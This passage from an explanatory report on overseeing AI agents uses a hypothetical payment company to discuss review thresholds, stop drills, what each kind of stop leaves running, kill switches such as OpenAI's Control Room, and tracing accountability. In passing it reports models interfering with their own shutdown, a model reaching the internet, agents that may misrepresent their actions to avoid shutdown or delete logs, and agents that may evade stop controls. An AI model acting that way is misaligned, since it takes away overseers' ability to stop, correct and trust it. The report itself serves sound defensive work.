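The better choice changes during an incident. If an alert has come in and half the current payments are wrong, A is preferable unless holding up a sound payment costs more than about 1,700 euros. The company can use the same reviewers in both situations, telling them to let doubtful payments through on a normal day, within reason, and to hold them after an alert. It should then test whether they make the switch.

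### Measuring the reviewer and the agent together

Reviewers rarely see everything an agent does. The company usually selects which actions they review, so its overall error rate depends on that selection as well as on the agent and the reviewer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Scale AI, offers a way to measure all three as one system.

In the version they tested, the agent states how confident it is in each answer. The company accepts answers above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a person. The share of cases that end up right is then

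R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that are right after the review. The average cost of a case is the agent's own cost plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review. The method searches one half of the cases for the cheapest confidence threshold that meets a target. It then fixes the threshold and tries it on the other half. The system qualifies only if a cautious estimate, the lower end of a 95% confidence range, still meets the target.

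Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the models to qualify at a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

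Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because it used only five levels of confidence, which left so few possible thresholds that every case had to go to a person. GLM-5.2 needed review for only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but its cautious estimate, 72.5%, was too low to qualify.

If the payment company reviewed the same shares of its 8,640 daily payments, at one minute each, the reviews would take about 56 hours a day with GPT-5.4 and about 43 with Sonnet 5. An agent whose confidence is a good guide to its errors could therefore save the company more review time than one that is slightly more accurate.

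The weak point is h, the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Nobody reviewed the selected cases in this study, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%. They acknowledge this and calculate that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if h were about 68%, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%.

A planted-error test can supply the missing number. Suppose that half the cases sent to a reviewer are right, that the reviewer corrects every error they catch, and that a wrongly rejected answer counts as a failure. Then h is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound cases that the reviewer leaves alone:

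- Reviewer A: h = (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 75%
- Reviewer B: h = (0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 77.5%

If they performed like this on the hospital records, each would be good enough to work with Sonnet 5 but not with GPT-5.4. A company that relied on the assumed 90% would not find this out. It is also optimistic to assume that reviewers correct everything they catch, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* recognised some defects but failed to fix them.

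Neither formula includes the time a reviewer takes. This may not matter much for hospital audits of past cases, but the payment company loses 12,000 euros for every minute its supervisor takes to decide.

### The assessment time at the payment company

The company's plan gives the supervisor one minute to establish that payments are wrong and still going out. The supervisor did this in the tabletop exercise, but the facilitator had read out a clear alert and then a supplier's complaint, which left the supervisor little to find out.

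The auditor now tests the step during a normal night shift. The supervisor receives several alerts over a few hours. Most concern unusual but legitimate payments, and one concerns a planted series of payments to a changed bank account. The supervisor judges them all correctly but needs 10 minutes to recognise that the planted payments are a problem.

According to the log, the supervisor spent two minutes reading the agent's plausible explanation that the supplier had changed banks, five minutes finding the supplier's contract in another system, and the last three minutes searching the bank's records for further payments to the same account. The supervisor would have received full marks on a test that recorded only answers.

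With the times measured so far, which are 5 minutes to detect, 10 to assess and 10 to decide, and the planned minute each for the stop and its confirmation, the stopping time is 27 minutes. The loss would be

27 × 6 × 2,000 = 324,000 euros,

or more than five times the limit.

It is better to shorten the supervisor's search than to tell them to hurry, which would probably just produce worse judgements. Passi and Singh describe how the lead researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory checked an analysis of walking flies with one simple plot. A fly's left and right legs move alternately, so if the two lines on the plot don't, something has already gone wrong. The payment company's alert could likewise show the account being paid, with the number of payments to it in the last five minutes, next to the account in the contract. The alert should take these details directly from the contract system and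 the bank, because the supervisor lost two minutes to the agent's own explanation, which was misleading.

This display would help only with changed bank details. A duplicate invoice goes to the right account, so the supervisor would need to see earlier payments for the same order. The auditor should repeat the test with an error that the new display wasn't designed for.

The company could also loosen the rule from the tabletop exercise and let the supervisor pause all payments on an alert alone. Ten minutes of checking would then only delay 60 payments, so the supervisor could object as readily as reviewer A. This works only if the pause actually halts the payments.

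## Live drills that test whether agents can be stopped

In a stop drill, someone orders running agents to stop, and testers check whether all activity has stopped and the agents have lost all access. Homeland Security Newswire carried a proposal for such tests, called stand-down drills, in November 2026. Under the proposal, organisations, especially those in national security and critical infrastructure, would give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will stop when ordered. They would also test teams of agents together, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do as a group.

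Models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests by Palisade Research, according to Antena 3's *Cercetatorii susțin ca Chatgpt o3 a ocolit oprirea sa într-un test controlat*. But a stop can fail even when the model doesn't resist, if the order reaches one part of the system while another part keeps running.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

Staff can stop an agent in at least five ways, and some activity can survive each of them.

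| Act | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model's output | New decisions by the model | The action in progress, and scripts that the agent has already written |
| End the agent's process | The program that runs the agent on one computer | Processes that it started elsewhere, scheduled tasks, and any program that restarts agents after a crash |
| Revoke credentials | New logins with those credentials | Sessions that are already open, and work under other accounts |
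| Cut network access | Traffic between the agents' computers and other systems | Work on those computers, and instructions that outside services have already received |
| Cancel queued work | Actions that a service has accepted but not yet carried out | Completed actions, and agents that fill the queue again |

At the invented payment company, the separate service that sends approved payments to the bank doesn't need the model and logs in with its own account. So the supervisor could end the agents' processes and revoke their credentials, and every payment in that service's queue would still go out. If the supervisor cancelled the queued payments but left the agents running, the agents would soon refill the queue.

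Staff should usually begin closest to the harm, which here means putting the queue on hold, then stop the agents, and then decide what to cancel. If they cut the network first, they may lose access to the queue.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covered several of these acts in interim advice on agents in August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may take more than stopping the AI process, and the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should keep the agents, the supporting infrastructure and the model service separate where possible.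 This should make it easier to cut one off without the others.

Other parts of the NCSC's advice make it easier to stop an agent later. If each agent has its own identity, staff can lock out one without locking out other agents or the employee who launched it. A proxy can add credentials to an agent's requests, so the agent never holds them and staff can withdraw them in one place. The NCSC also recommends credentials with the shortest viable lifetime, because these expire even if nobody revokes them. At the payment company, though, a ten-minute credential would outlast the five minutes allowed for the whole response, so staff would still need to be able to revoke it.

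The NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. Until then, an organisation has to define "immediately" in seconds or minutes before it can set a pass mark for a drill.

### What OpenAI's 35 seconds measure

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops research jobs by refusing them further output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts, and sends that number to the inference engine (the software that runs the model) whenever it needs output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has ordered a stop.

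OpenAI put the control in the inference engines, so it doesn't depend on the job responding to any command. It chose the engines because its research code is decentralised and changes often, while requests to models pass through a smaller number of uniform paths. The system also fails closed, meaning the engines refuse all requests if they can't reach Control Room. A breakdown therefore interrupts research but doesn't let jobs run without authorisation.

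According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. The delay occurs because the system stores recent authorisations in a cache instead of checking every request afresh, so a job can briefly keep using an old authorisation after the order. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

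The 35 seconds don't include the time before the stop order. In September, OpenAI's monitors quickly caught the model that had found a way onto the internet. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the run still continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, because staff were confused about whether the monitor should have stopped it automatically. A faster switch would not have helped while nobody used it. Control Room may help more by letting monitors send the stop order themselves, as they now can for some alerts.

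The figure also doesn't cover what happens after the model's output stops. CIOL notes that the research process may keep running, although it can no longer get output through the controlled engines. Control Room halts the model's output, but the other four acts in the table above need other controls. If the payment company had such a system, a 35-second stop would fit easily within its one-minute limit, but payments already in the queue would still go to the bank.

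Control Room also protects only jobs whose engine performs the check. OpenAI says it continuously searches for engines that bypass the check. The system covers research but not ChatGPT, for which OpenAI says it has other ways to take models offline. OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The 35-second figure is so far only OpenAI's statement about its own design. A drill under heavy load, with a job that has started other processes, would be better evidence.

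### A precedent from automated trading

Financial firms faced the same problem when they handed trading to algorithms. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The update accidentally switched on an old function on the eighth server, which began sending orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. The system produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

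Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system remained connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function as well. Knight would probably have lost much less if staff had disconnected the system before investigating. Staff also shouldn't have to invent a way to stop a system during an incident, since a hasty change can spread the fault, as it did here.

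Since 2018, Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Article 14 requires them to be able to shut down their algorithms without causing disorderly trading, and to review and test their business continuity arrangements every year.

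The kill function cancels only unfilled orders. Knight's losses came from shares it had already bought and sold, so cancelling its remaining orders would have limited the damage without undoing it. AI agents can also be harder to stop than a trading algorithm. A trading venue keeps a list of a firm's open orders, but an agent's unfinished work may be spread over several services with no common list. A company that wants the equivalent of a kill function has to create that list itself.

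### How to run a stop drill

*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece by Tsipursky, outlines a drill for broadband providers. An authorised employee has a test agent carry out several harmless simulated changes, with a vendor notification pending and an account update queued. The employee withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid and the delegated tasks ended. The piece reports no results, but other organisations can easily adapt the design.

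The drill should start in a copy of the system where no action can do harm. The payment company would use its normal harness, services and types of credentials, with invented suppliers and a test account at the bank. But the engineers who build the copy may leave out a service they have forgotten, and a forgotten service is especially likely to keep running after a stop. If the drill succeeds, the company should therefore repeat it on the live system at a quiet hour, with one-euro transfers between its own accounts. As with planted errors, a second person watches and can call off the test.

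The testers then start several agents at their normal pace and have them delegate some of the work. One batch might wait at the payment service while a subagent checks suppliers' details. A third task could be an email to the testers, scheduled for 20 minutes after the stop order because staff may have stopped looking by then.

The auditor picks a moment when the agents are halfway through a task and tells the supervisor to stop them. Only the auditor and the person who can call off the test know when the order will come, because engineers who knew might clear the queues beforehand. The supervisor has to use the login and control panel that would be available at night. The company has already used its tabletop exercise to settle who may give the order to stop.

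Eurasia Review suggests harder versions of the drill in which an outside service fails, an input becomes unreliable, or the agent can finish its task only by exceeding its permissions. An agent that finishes through an unauthorised workaround fails the test, however good the result. The payment company could also disable the normal control panel to see whether the supervisor knows another way to stop the agents.

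For each kind of stop, the testers record when staff sent the command, when the system acknowledged it and when the last related action took place. The time between the acknowledgement and the last action matters most, because a dashboard may show that the stop succeeded while the agents are still acting. The times of actions should come from systems that the agents can't alter. The payment company can get them from its access system, the payment service and the bank. Testers should also try to log in with the old credentials, since a refused login is better evidence than a setting marked "revoked".

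### How long to watch the logs

An empty log is good evidence only if the testers watch it for long enough. Suppose that one process has survived and acts at random, on average λ times a minute. The probability that it does nothing for t minutes is

e^(−λt),

which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. A process that makes 6 payments a minute would almost certainly reveal itself within 30 seconds. One that acts every ten minutes on average could need half an hour of watching, and a task scheduled for Monday would leave no trace all weekend.

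Counting the payments is faster. Every payment the agents approved must be paid, on hold or cancelled. If the totals for these three groups add up to the number approved, no known payment is missing. The count won't include anything the agents did outside the normal process, so the testers should still watch the logs afterwards. But they can do this while the agents are stopped and no further known payments can go out.

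### Working without the agents, and restarting them

While the agents are stopped, staff should try to carry on the essential work by hand. If a clerk needed three minutes for each of the agents' 8,640 daily payments, the company would need 432 hours of work a day, or 54 clerks working eight hours each. It can't replace the agents this way, but it can list the payments that mustn't wait, and one clerk could make 100 of those in five hours. Eurasia Review recommends such practice so that an organisation never becomes too dependent on an AI system to withdraw its authority. Practice may also make supervisors more willing to order a stop, because they know the most urgent suppliers will get their money.

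Restarting can cause new harm. Agents that resume from an old list may pay invoices that the queue had already paid. Gulf News describes a similar case and says staff need to establish which payments are complete, which are pending and which they can still stop. Staff may also have to correct records, since a stop doesn't reverse earlier changes. The company should decide in advance who approves a restart, which may require both technical and business staff.

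A restart also doesn't mean that anyone has understood the fault, so the company should bring back one agent first, at a low rate and with new credentials. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run experiments with autonomous agents in office hours at first, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The same approach suits restarted agents.

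### How fast is fast enough

Eurasia Review's October 2026 proposal gives a standard for judging the result. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's significant actions outside its authorised scope "within the time the mission requires". If they can't, control has failed for that operation, whether or not the system intended to resist. No single deadline fits every case, because an industrial command can do harm far sooner than an administrative recommendation. The payment company bases its five-minute deadline on its loss limit.

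The proposal comes from an opinion piece on military systems, and no experiment has tested it. Its most useful feature is how it treats missing evidence. If the logs show that an agent exceeded its authority, that is a violation, and if they show that people couldn't contain it in time, control has failed. If the logs are missing or unreliable, control is unverified, and the organisation should reduce the agent's permissions in proportion to the risk. The drawback is that a broken log could slow down agents that are working properly. For payments, that seems better than letting agents continue just because nobody can prove that anything is wrong.

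Eurasia Review also warns against hiding occasional long delays in an average. Suppose nine of the company's ten full tests take 3 minutes and one takes 20. The average of 4.7 minutes is within the time limit, but the slowest response would cost 240,000 euros, four times the loss limit. The company should therefore report the longest time and find out what caused it. Where harm comes faster than any person can act, the harness has to enforce a preset limit.

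### Objections to kill switches

The most common objection to kill switches is that stopping an AI system can do damage. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software vendor ThoughtSpot, argues that shutting down everything because of one agent could cost a company more than the incident would have.

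Critics also say no single switch could reach every system. A large organisation may use thousands of models, agents and outside services. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch would be like trying to shut down the internet globally. Gulf News points out that even a model's developer can't necessarily stop copies that others run on their own computers.

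These arguments are strong against the kind of universal switch some politicians have proposed, but weaker against a switch for one company's own agents, because the company can list those agents and work out what stopping them would disrupt. TechRadar also argues that an emergency shutdown power would not have prevented this year's incidents at AI companies. That may be true, but the main purpose of stopping agents is to limit harm after prevention has failed.

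The critics propose narrower stops instead. TechRadar recommends that companies be able to revoke one agent's credentials, or its access to one database, without affecting anything else. In IT Brew, an executive at the security company DigiCert suggests dividing agents into small groups and giving each agent workload its own identity. Another expert recommends credentials that expire, so agents can't run forever. OpenAI has used a still narrower stop for long-running sessions. A monitor pauses a single session and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.

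A narrow stop requires staff to know which agent is at fault, and it may achieve little if agents share work or credentials. The payment company could instead stop a type of action, such as by holding all payments while the agents continue to read invoices and match them with orders. The supervisor then doesn't need to find the faulty agent first, and most of the work continues.

| Stop | What continues | When it fits |
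|---|---|---|
| Hold one supplier's payments | All other payments | The fault clearly concerns one supplier |
| Suspend one agent | The other agents' work | The logs identify the agent, and it shares no credentials |
| Hold all payments | Reading and matching invoices | Payments are wrong and the cause is unknown |
| Stop all agents and revoke their access | Only manual work | The agents are also changing records, or the hold has failed |

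The company also needs a rule for moving to a wider stop, such as stopping all agents if payments continue 30 seconds after a hold. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects the responsible team to pause the activity unless it can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before they act. The payment company could copy this principle, but it would need a much shorter deadline.

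IT Brew also questions whether an agent that can escape its limits could turn off the switch. A drill can test part of this by having the auditor log in with an agent's permissions and try to change the stop settings, restore a revoked credential or restart a process. If any attempt succeeds, the company has to move the control out of the agents' reach.

### The stop and its confirmation at the payment company

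The auditor runs the first drill on a test copy. The agents have approved 90 invented invoices, and the payment service has sent 40 payments to the test account when the order to stop comes.

| Clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The auditor gives the order to stop |
| 0:30 | The supervisor logs in with the emergency account for the first time |
| 1:00 | The agents' processes have ended, their credentials no longer work, and the control panel shows no active agents |
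| 2:00 | The supervisor opens the bank's test records and sees that a payment still arrives every ten seconds |
| 3:50 | The supervisor finds the payment service and puts its queue on hold |
| 5:00 | The counts match: 63 payments sent and 27 on hold, out of 90 approved |

The main agents stopped within the planned minute, but confirming that everything had ended took four more minutes. The service sent 23 payments after the stop order, worth 46,000 euros had they been real, and 17 of them went out after the control panel showed no active agents. Because the service's manual described a stop function, the company had said in its questionnaire that no payments would continue after a stop. The function worked, but the design was at fault because nobody had connected the function to the emergency account.

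The company now has a measured time for every step: 5 minutes to detect the problem, 10 to assess it, 10 to decide, 1 to stop the agents and 4 to confirm. The stopping time is 30 minutes and the loss is

30 × 6 × 2,000 = 360,000 euros,

or six times the limit. As in the original plan, this cautiously counts the confirmation at the full rate.

To fix this, the company lets the emergency account hold the payment service's queue as its first action, and displays the numbers of approved, sent and held payments side by side. It then repeats the drill. The total time is 5 minutes if a faster monitor detects the problem in 2 minutes, the supervisor acts within a minute of the alert without investigating first, and the hold and the confirmation take a minute each. The supervisor would still need time to find out what went wrong, but the payments would be on hold in the meantime.

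## Tracing an action back to the people who answer for it

Once the payments have stopped, the hypothetical company still has to find out who was responsible for them and what it owes the suppliers who weren't paid. Both tasks fall under accountability, which covers four things, and a company can have one without the others.

| Meaning | Question | What the company needs for one wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
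| Authorisation | Who allowed it? | The rule that lets agents pay invoices, and the person who approved that rule |
| Explanation | Why did it happen? | Records of how the agent came to pay this account |
| Answerability | Who must justify it, and to whom? | An owner whom the board can question and, if necessary, replace |
| Remedy | Who puts it right? | Someone who can pay the supplier promptly |

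A company with perfect logs may have no owner, and one that pays compensation at once may never learn which agent was at fault.

Answerability is closest to what scholars usually mean by accountability. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a board or a regulator, which can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose consequences. An AI agent can produce an explanation, but it can't lose its job or pay a fine, so the actor has to be a person or an organisation.

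Since 2004, philosophers have discussed whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap, meaning harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. *AUDITA* (2026) lists four such gaps: in blame, in moral accountability, in accountability to the public, and in people's active responsibility for preventing harm. It proposes certified records that investigators could use to establish what caused the harm. It aims to close only the gaps in blame and public accountability; better records don't by themselves make anyone feel responsible before harm occurs.

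### The trace exercise

In a trace exercise, an auditor picks a past action at random, starts a clock and asks staff to show from records what happened and who answers for it. At the payment company, the auditor should pick from the bank's list of payments, because a list from the agents' own log would leave out anything the agents failed to record. The auditor should include some payments that are several months old, to test whether the records still exist. The engineer who built the system shouldn't help, since that person may be away when a regulator calls.

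To trace an action, staff have to produce the instruction, the permission used, the agent and any delegated process, the reviewer's decision, the named owner and the parties to notify. The company sets the time limit in advance. If its bank wants to hear about wrong payments within four hours, for example, the company might allow two hours for the trace, which leaves time to check the result and contact the parties.

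Evidence that rests on the agent's own account doesn't count. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security vendor's co-founder, recommends treating that account as a claim and relying on the logs of the systems the agent acted on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from four other countries co-wrote, warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. It also describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and deletes the firewall logs because an employee asks it to "clean up". So agents must not be able to change the records either.

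The trace also has to end with a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for cases where an agent acts with a valid credential but nobody can connect the action to a task a person authorised. It describes these actions as more dangerous than actions without a credential, because they pass every formal check. In an example from the Australian guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then approves payments through the agent, leaving logs that look normal. A tester who checked only that the credential was valid would pass those payments.

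*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer must be able to tell whether each permission was valid at the time of the action. The company's current list of permissions can't show this if someone has changed it since. *SARC* (2026) warns against summaries such as "the agent decided", which don't show whether a person had delegated the decision or the agent made it on its own.

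The auditor should ask about the payment's details as well as the payment itself. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that an action can look compliant until someone traces where its contents came from. A payment of the right amount to a listed supplier may still use an account number that the agent took from an email instead of from the contract.

Staff can't fill a gap in the records by giving the agent the same invoice again. Incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which reports on a May 2026 NIST workshop.

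### One payment traced

The auditor picks a payment of 2,000 euros that is 45 days old. After two hours, staff have produced the following.

| Item | Pass condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Someone with authority at the time asked for the work | Passed: an employee's purchase order, and a standing instruction to pay matching invoices |
| Permission | It was valid at the time and covered this payment | Passed: a service account that may pay up to 2,000 euros at a time |
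| Agent and delegated process | Independent records identify every step from invoice to bank | Failed: four agents share the service account |
| Reviewer's decision | Records show who decided and on what information, or which rule exempted the payment | Passed: a rule exempted it, and the head of purchasing at the time had signed the rule |
| Named owner | The person accepts, when the auditor calls, that they answer for the payment | Failed: the owner changed jobs two months ago |
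| Parties to notify | There is a current contact for each | Open: a list exists, but nobody has tried the contacts |

For its questionnaire, the company listed everything one agent did in 24 hours, using activity notes that the agents write themselves. The payment service and the bank record only the account that the four agents share, so if an agent leaves a payment out of its notes, staff can't tell which agent made it. When a member of staff asks, one agent replies that it made the payment and gives a plausible reason, but the auditor doesn't accept this as evidence.

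The shared account also prevents the company from checking some of its own rules. For example, it could not check a rule that no agent may both match an invoice and approve its payment. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a log lacks a field that a rule depends on, compliance with that rule is "undecidable", however many events the log contains. The paper also proposes measuring the share of actions for which the whole chain of responsibility is on record. At the payment company this share is zero, because every payment goes through the same account.

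The policy names the head of purchasing as the agents' owner, but the company's register of agents still lists the previous head, who left the post two months ago. The new head took part in the tabletop exercise, but nobody had told them that they answer for the agents. The policy also names a deputy, who assumed that the new head had taken over. In the 60 days when nobody knew they were responsible for the agents, the agents released about 518,000 payments, worth just over a billion euros.

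The company can make these repairs:

- Each agent gets its own identity, and the payment service records it with every payment, together with the number of the task. Before splitting the account, engineers need to know what else uses it. Saul recommends cataloguing service accounts, keys and delegation tokens before an incident.
- The payment service writes the log to a store that the agents can't reach.
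- The register names both a post and a person. When the personnel system records a job change, it alerts the deputy, who answers for the agents until the successor has signed for them.
- If nobody has signed after five working days, the harness holds all payments above a low limit.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. The third links entries by codes computed from their contents, so that altering one breaks the chain, and the highest adds digital signatures that outsiders can verify. In tests they cite, a program that checks each action before it happens and writes records of the highest level added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a company that makes a payment every ten seconds. But a signature proves only that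 nobody changed the entry after it was signed, not that the entry is complete. The program recorded which component acted but only part of the delegation behind the action.

These repairs can't help with past payments, because the system never captured the missing fields. Researchers have tried to recover missing authorship from hidden statistical patterns in the text that agents write. Nian and colleagues report that this method correctly attributed 22% to 24% of the content when all agent identifiers were removed. That is better than the alternatives they tested, but far too low to settle a payment dispute.

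A single trace can expose a fault that affects every payment, such as the shared account. The auditor needs many traces to estimate how often records are incomplete, as with planted events.

Even a complete trace may not reveal why an agent acted. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes records that show which agents acted under a given delegation and what data they touched, but not whether, for example, hidden text in an invoice prompted the action.

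### Can people answer for decisions they no longer make?

Shabad's argument in *The three-year test* (2026) implies that little would change if the new head of purchasing signed the register. He argues that people can answer for a decision only if they authored it, meaning they understood the context, weighed the alternatives and could have chosen differently. When a company delegates decisions to agents, the people who remain responsible on paper can describe what the system did but can't answer for it. He expects this to get worse as experienced staff retire and their successors learn to use the tool without learning the judgement behind it.

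His test is whether a senior leader could defend an important decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without preparation or documents. He gives the example of Danske Bank, whose board could not answer many of the Danish regulator's questions about its money-laundering scandal. The example only partly supports him, because the regulator attributed this to poorly documented decisions, so better records would have helped. He also does not indicate that automation caused the problem.

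The usual reply is that organisations already hold managers responsible for work they don't do. When clerks paid the invoices, the head of purchasing didn't approve each one, but still answered for whom the company hired, what limits it set and how it reacted to warnings. At their present rate, the agents would make about 9.5 million payments in three years, and nobody could be the author of them all. But someone decided that the agents may pay up to 2,000 euros without review, and Shabad's test makes sense for that decision. A commenter on *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, likewise wants organisations to justify every authority they delegate and to record what agents do with it.

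But agents differ from clerks in ways that weaken the reply. A clerk can object to a bad instruction, has a reputation to lose and may be personally liable. The World Economic Forum compares introducing an agent to hiring an employee, but says governance has to make up for agents' lack of clear legal status, moral responsibility and concern for their reputation. Managers have also usually done their clerks' work themselves, whereas the next generation of managers may not have done the work their agents do.

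The reply therefore seems right for owners who understand the work and can change how much the agents may do, but it fails for other owners. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) summarises a similar condition from philosophical work on autonomous weapons: meaningful human control requires that the system respond to people's moral reasons and that its results be traceable to identifiable people. A trace exercise tests only the second requirement.

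The company can test the owner's understanding with a milder version of Shabad's exercise. The auditor asks the new head of purchasing to explain, without notes, why the agents may pay up to 2,000 euros without review and what would persuade them to lower the limit. The new head doesn't know, because the predecessor never passed on the reasons. Shabad recommends treating the departure of experienced staff as a governance event. In this case, a one-hour handover would probably have been enough to pass on the reasons.

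### Testing an owner's authority

An owner with real authority has a budget, access, the right to say no, and a record of having used that right. The auditor can test each of these.

To test the budget, the auditor asks the owner to order something small that the oversight needs, such as a 3,000-euro review of the logs, and sees whether the order goes through without a superior's approval. To test access, the auditor asks the owner to open the records of one payment and lower an agent's limit in a test account. An owner who has to ask an engineer to do both depends on that engineer being willing and at work.

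The owner's right to refuse a change is harder to test because it matters only when someone more powerful wants the change. With the chief executive's knowledge, the auditor has the head of finance propose doubling the agents' speed to 12 payments a minute. This would halve the time available to stop them, from 5 minutes to 2.5, so the owner should refuse. The head of finance then insists. The auditor records whether the refusal stands, and whether an engineer would have made the change anyway.

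Past refusals are better evidence because nobody staged them. The auditor asks for the last three permission requests that the owner refused and checks in the access system that the agents never received those permissions. If the owner has approved every request for a year, the auditor can give the same requests to an independent expert, without the owner's decisions, and compare the expert's decisions with the owner's.

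### Responsibility shared with providers and contractors

The payment company doesn't control everything its agents do, because a vendor runs them using another company's model. Ethicists use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a result that nobody seems responsible for it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in present agent systems can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced. It leaves open whether the responsible party should be the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent.

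Bahidika proposes dividing responsibility in proportion to control. Developers would answer for foreseeable failures of the model, deployers for how they configure it, and users for the goals they set. Deployers would usually also answer for harm that nobody could have foreseen, because they are best placed to insure against it. In one of her scenarios, a shop's agent wrongly grants a small refund, and Bahidika holds the shop mainly responsible because it set the limit on refunds. In another, an AI personal assistant sends its user's money to the wrong recipient, and Bahidika mainly blames the developer for allowing such transfers without approval.

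By this reasoning, the payment company would answer for most wrong payments, since it chose the 2,000-euro limit and exempted those payments from review. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because Bahidika gives no way to measure control. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes computing responsibility from records of each contribution. A calculation might show how much each component contributed to an error, but a contract or a court would still have to settle who pays.

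The company can test its contracts with a trial notification. It takes the payment from the trace exercise, pretends that the money went to the wrong account, and contacts everyone on its list with a message clearly marked as an exercise. SANS suggests that a company know whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers if a vendor's own test causes a breach. In a trial notification, staff make the call and the request.

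The bank's fraud desk answers in six minutes. The supplier's contact has left, and it takes 50 minutes to find someone else. The vendor's system acknowledges the message at once, but a person replies only after 26 hours. That person says that the contract obliges the vendor to help after a security breach, and that the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days. The payment is 45 days old, so the vendor's logs of it should already be gone.

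The vendor's point about the contract matters because a contract that covers only security breaches may give the company no right to help when an agent that nobody attacked pays the wrong supplier. In a security breach, someone attacks a system, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains this distinction, which three US agencies drew in October 2026, and gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger contract terms on notification and vendors' duties, and stressed that responders need access to useful evidence.

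The company should negotiate a contract that covers harmful actions by the agents whatever their cause, requires a person to reply by a set deadline, and obliges the vendor to preserve logs on request. The company also needs the vendor to pass on notices from the model's developer, because it may have no contract with the developer itself. TechRadar considers even the typical 90 days too short for keeping logs, since notices of some incidents this year took nearly that long or longer to arrive.

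Notices must also reach the company. The auditor can test this by sending one to the company's public security address and timing how long it takes to reach the owner. To test the remedy, a friendly supplier can, with the auditor's agreement, call to report that its money never arrived. The auditor counts how many people the supplier has to speak to before reaching someone who can authorise a new payment.

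### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

An agent's action is easier to trace if the company has written down beforehand what it authorised the agent to do. The World Economic Forum's playbook offers a format for this, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one use of an agent system in one workflow. Its seven sections record the agents' purpose and owner, the setting, their authority, the technical controls, the test evidence, incidents and changes, and the approvals.

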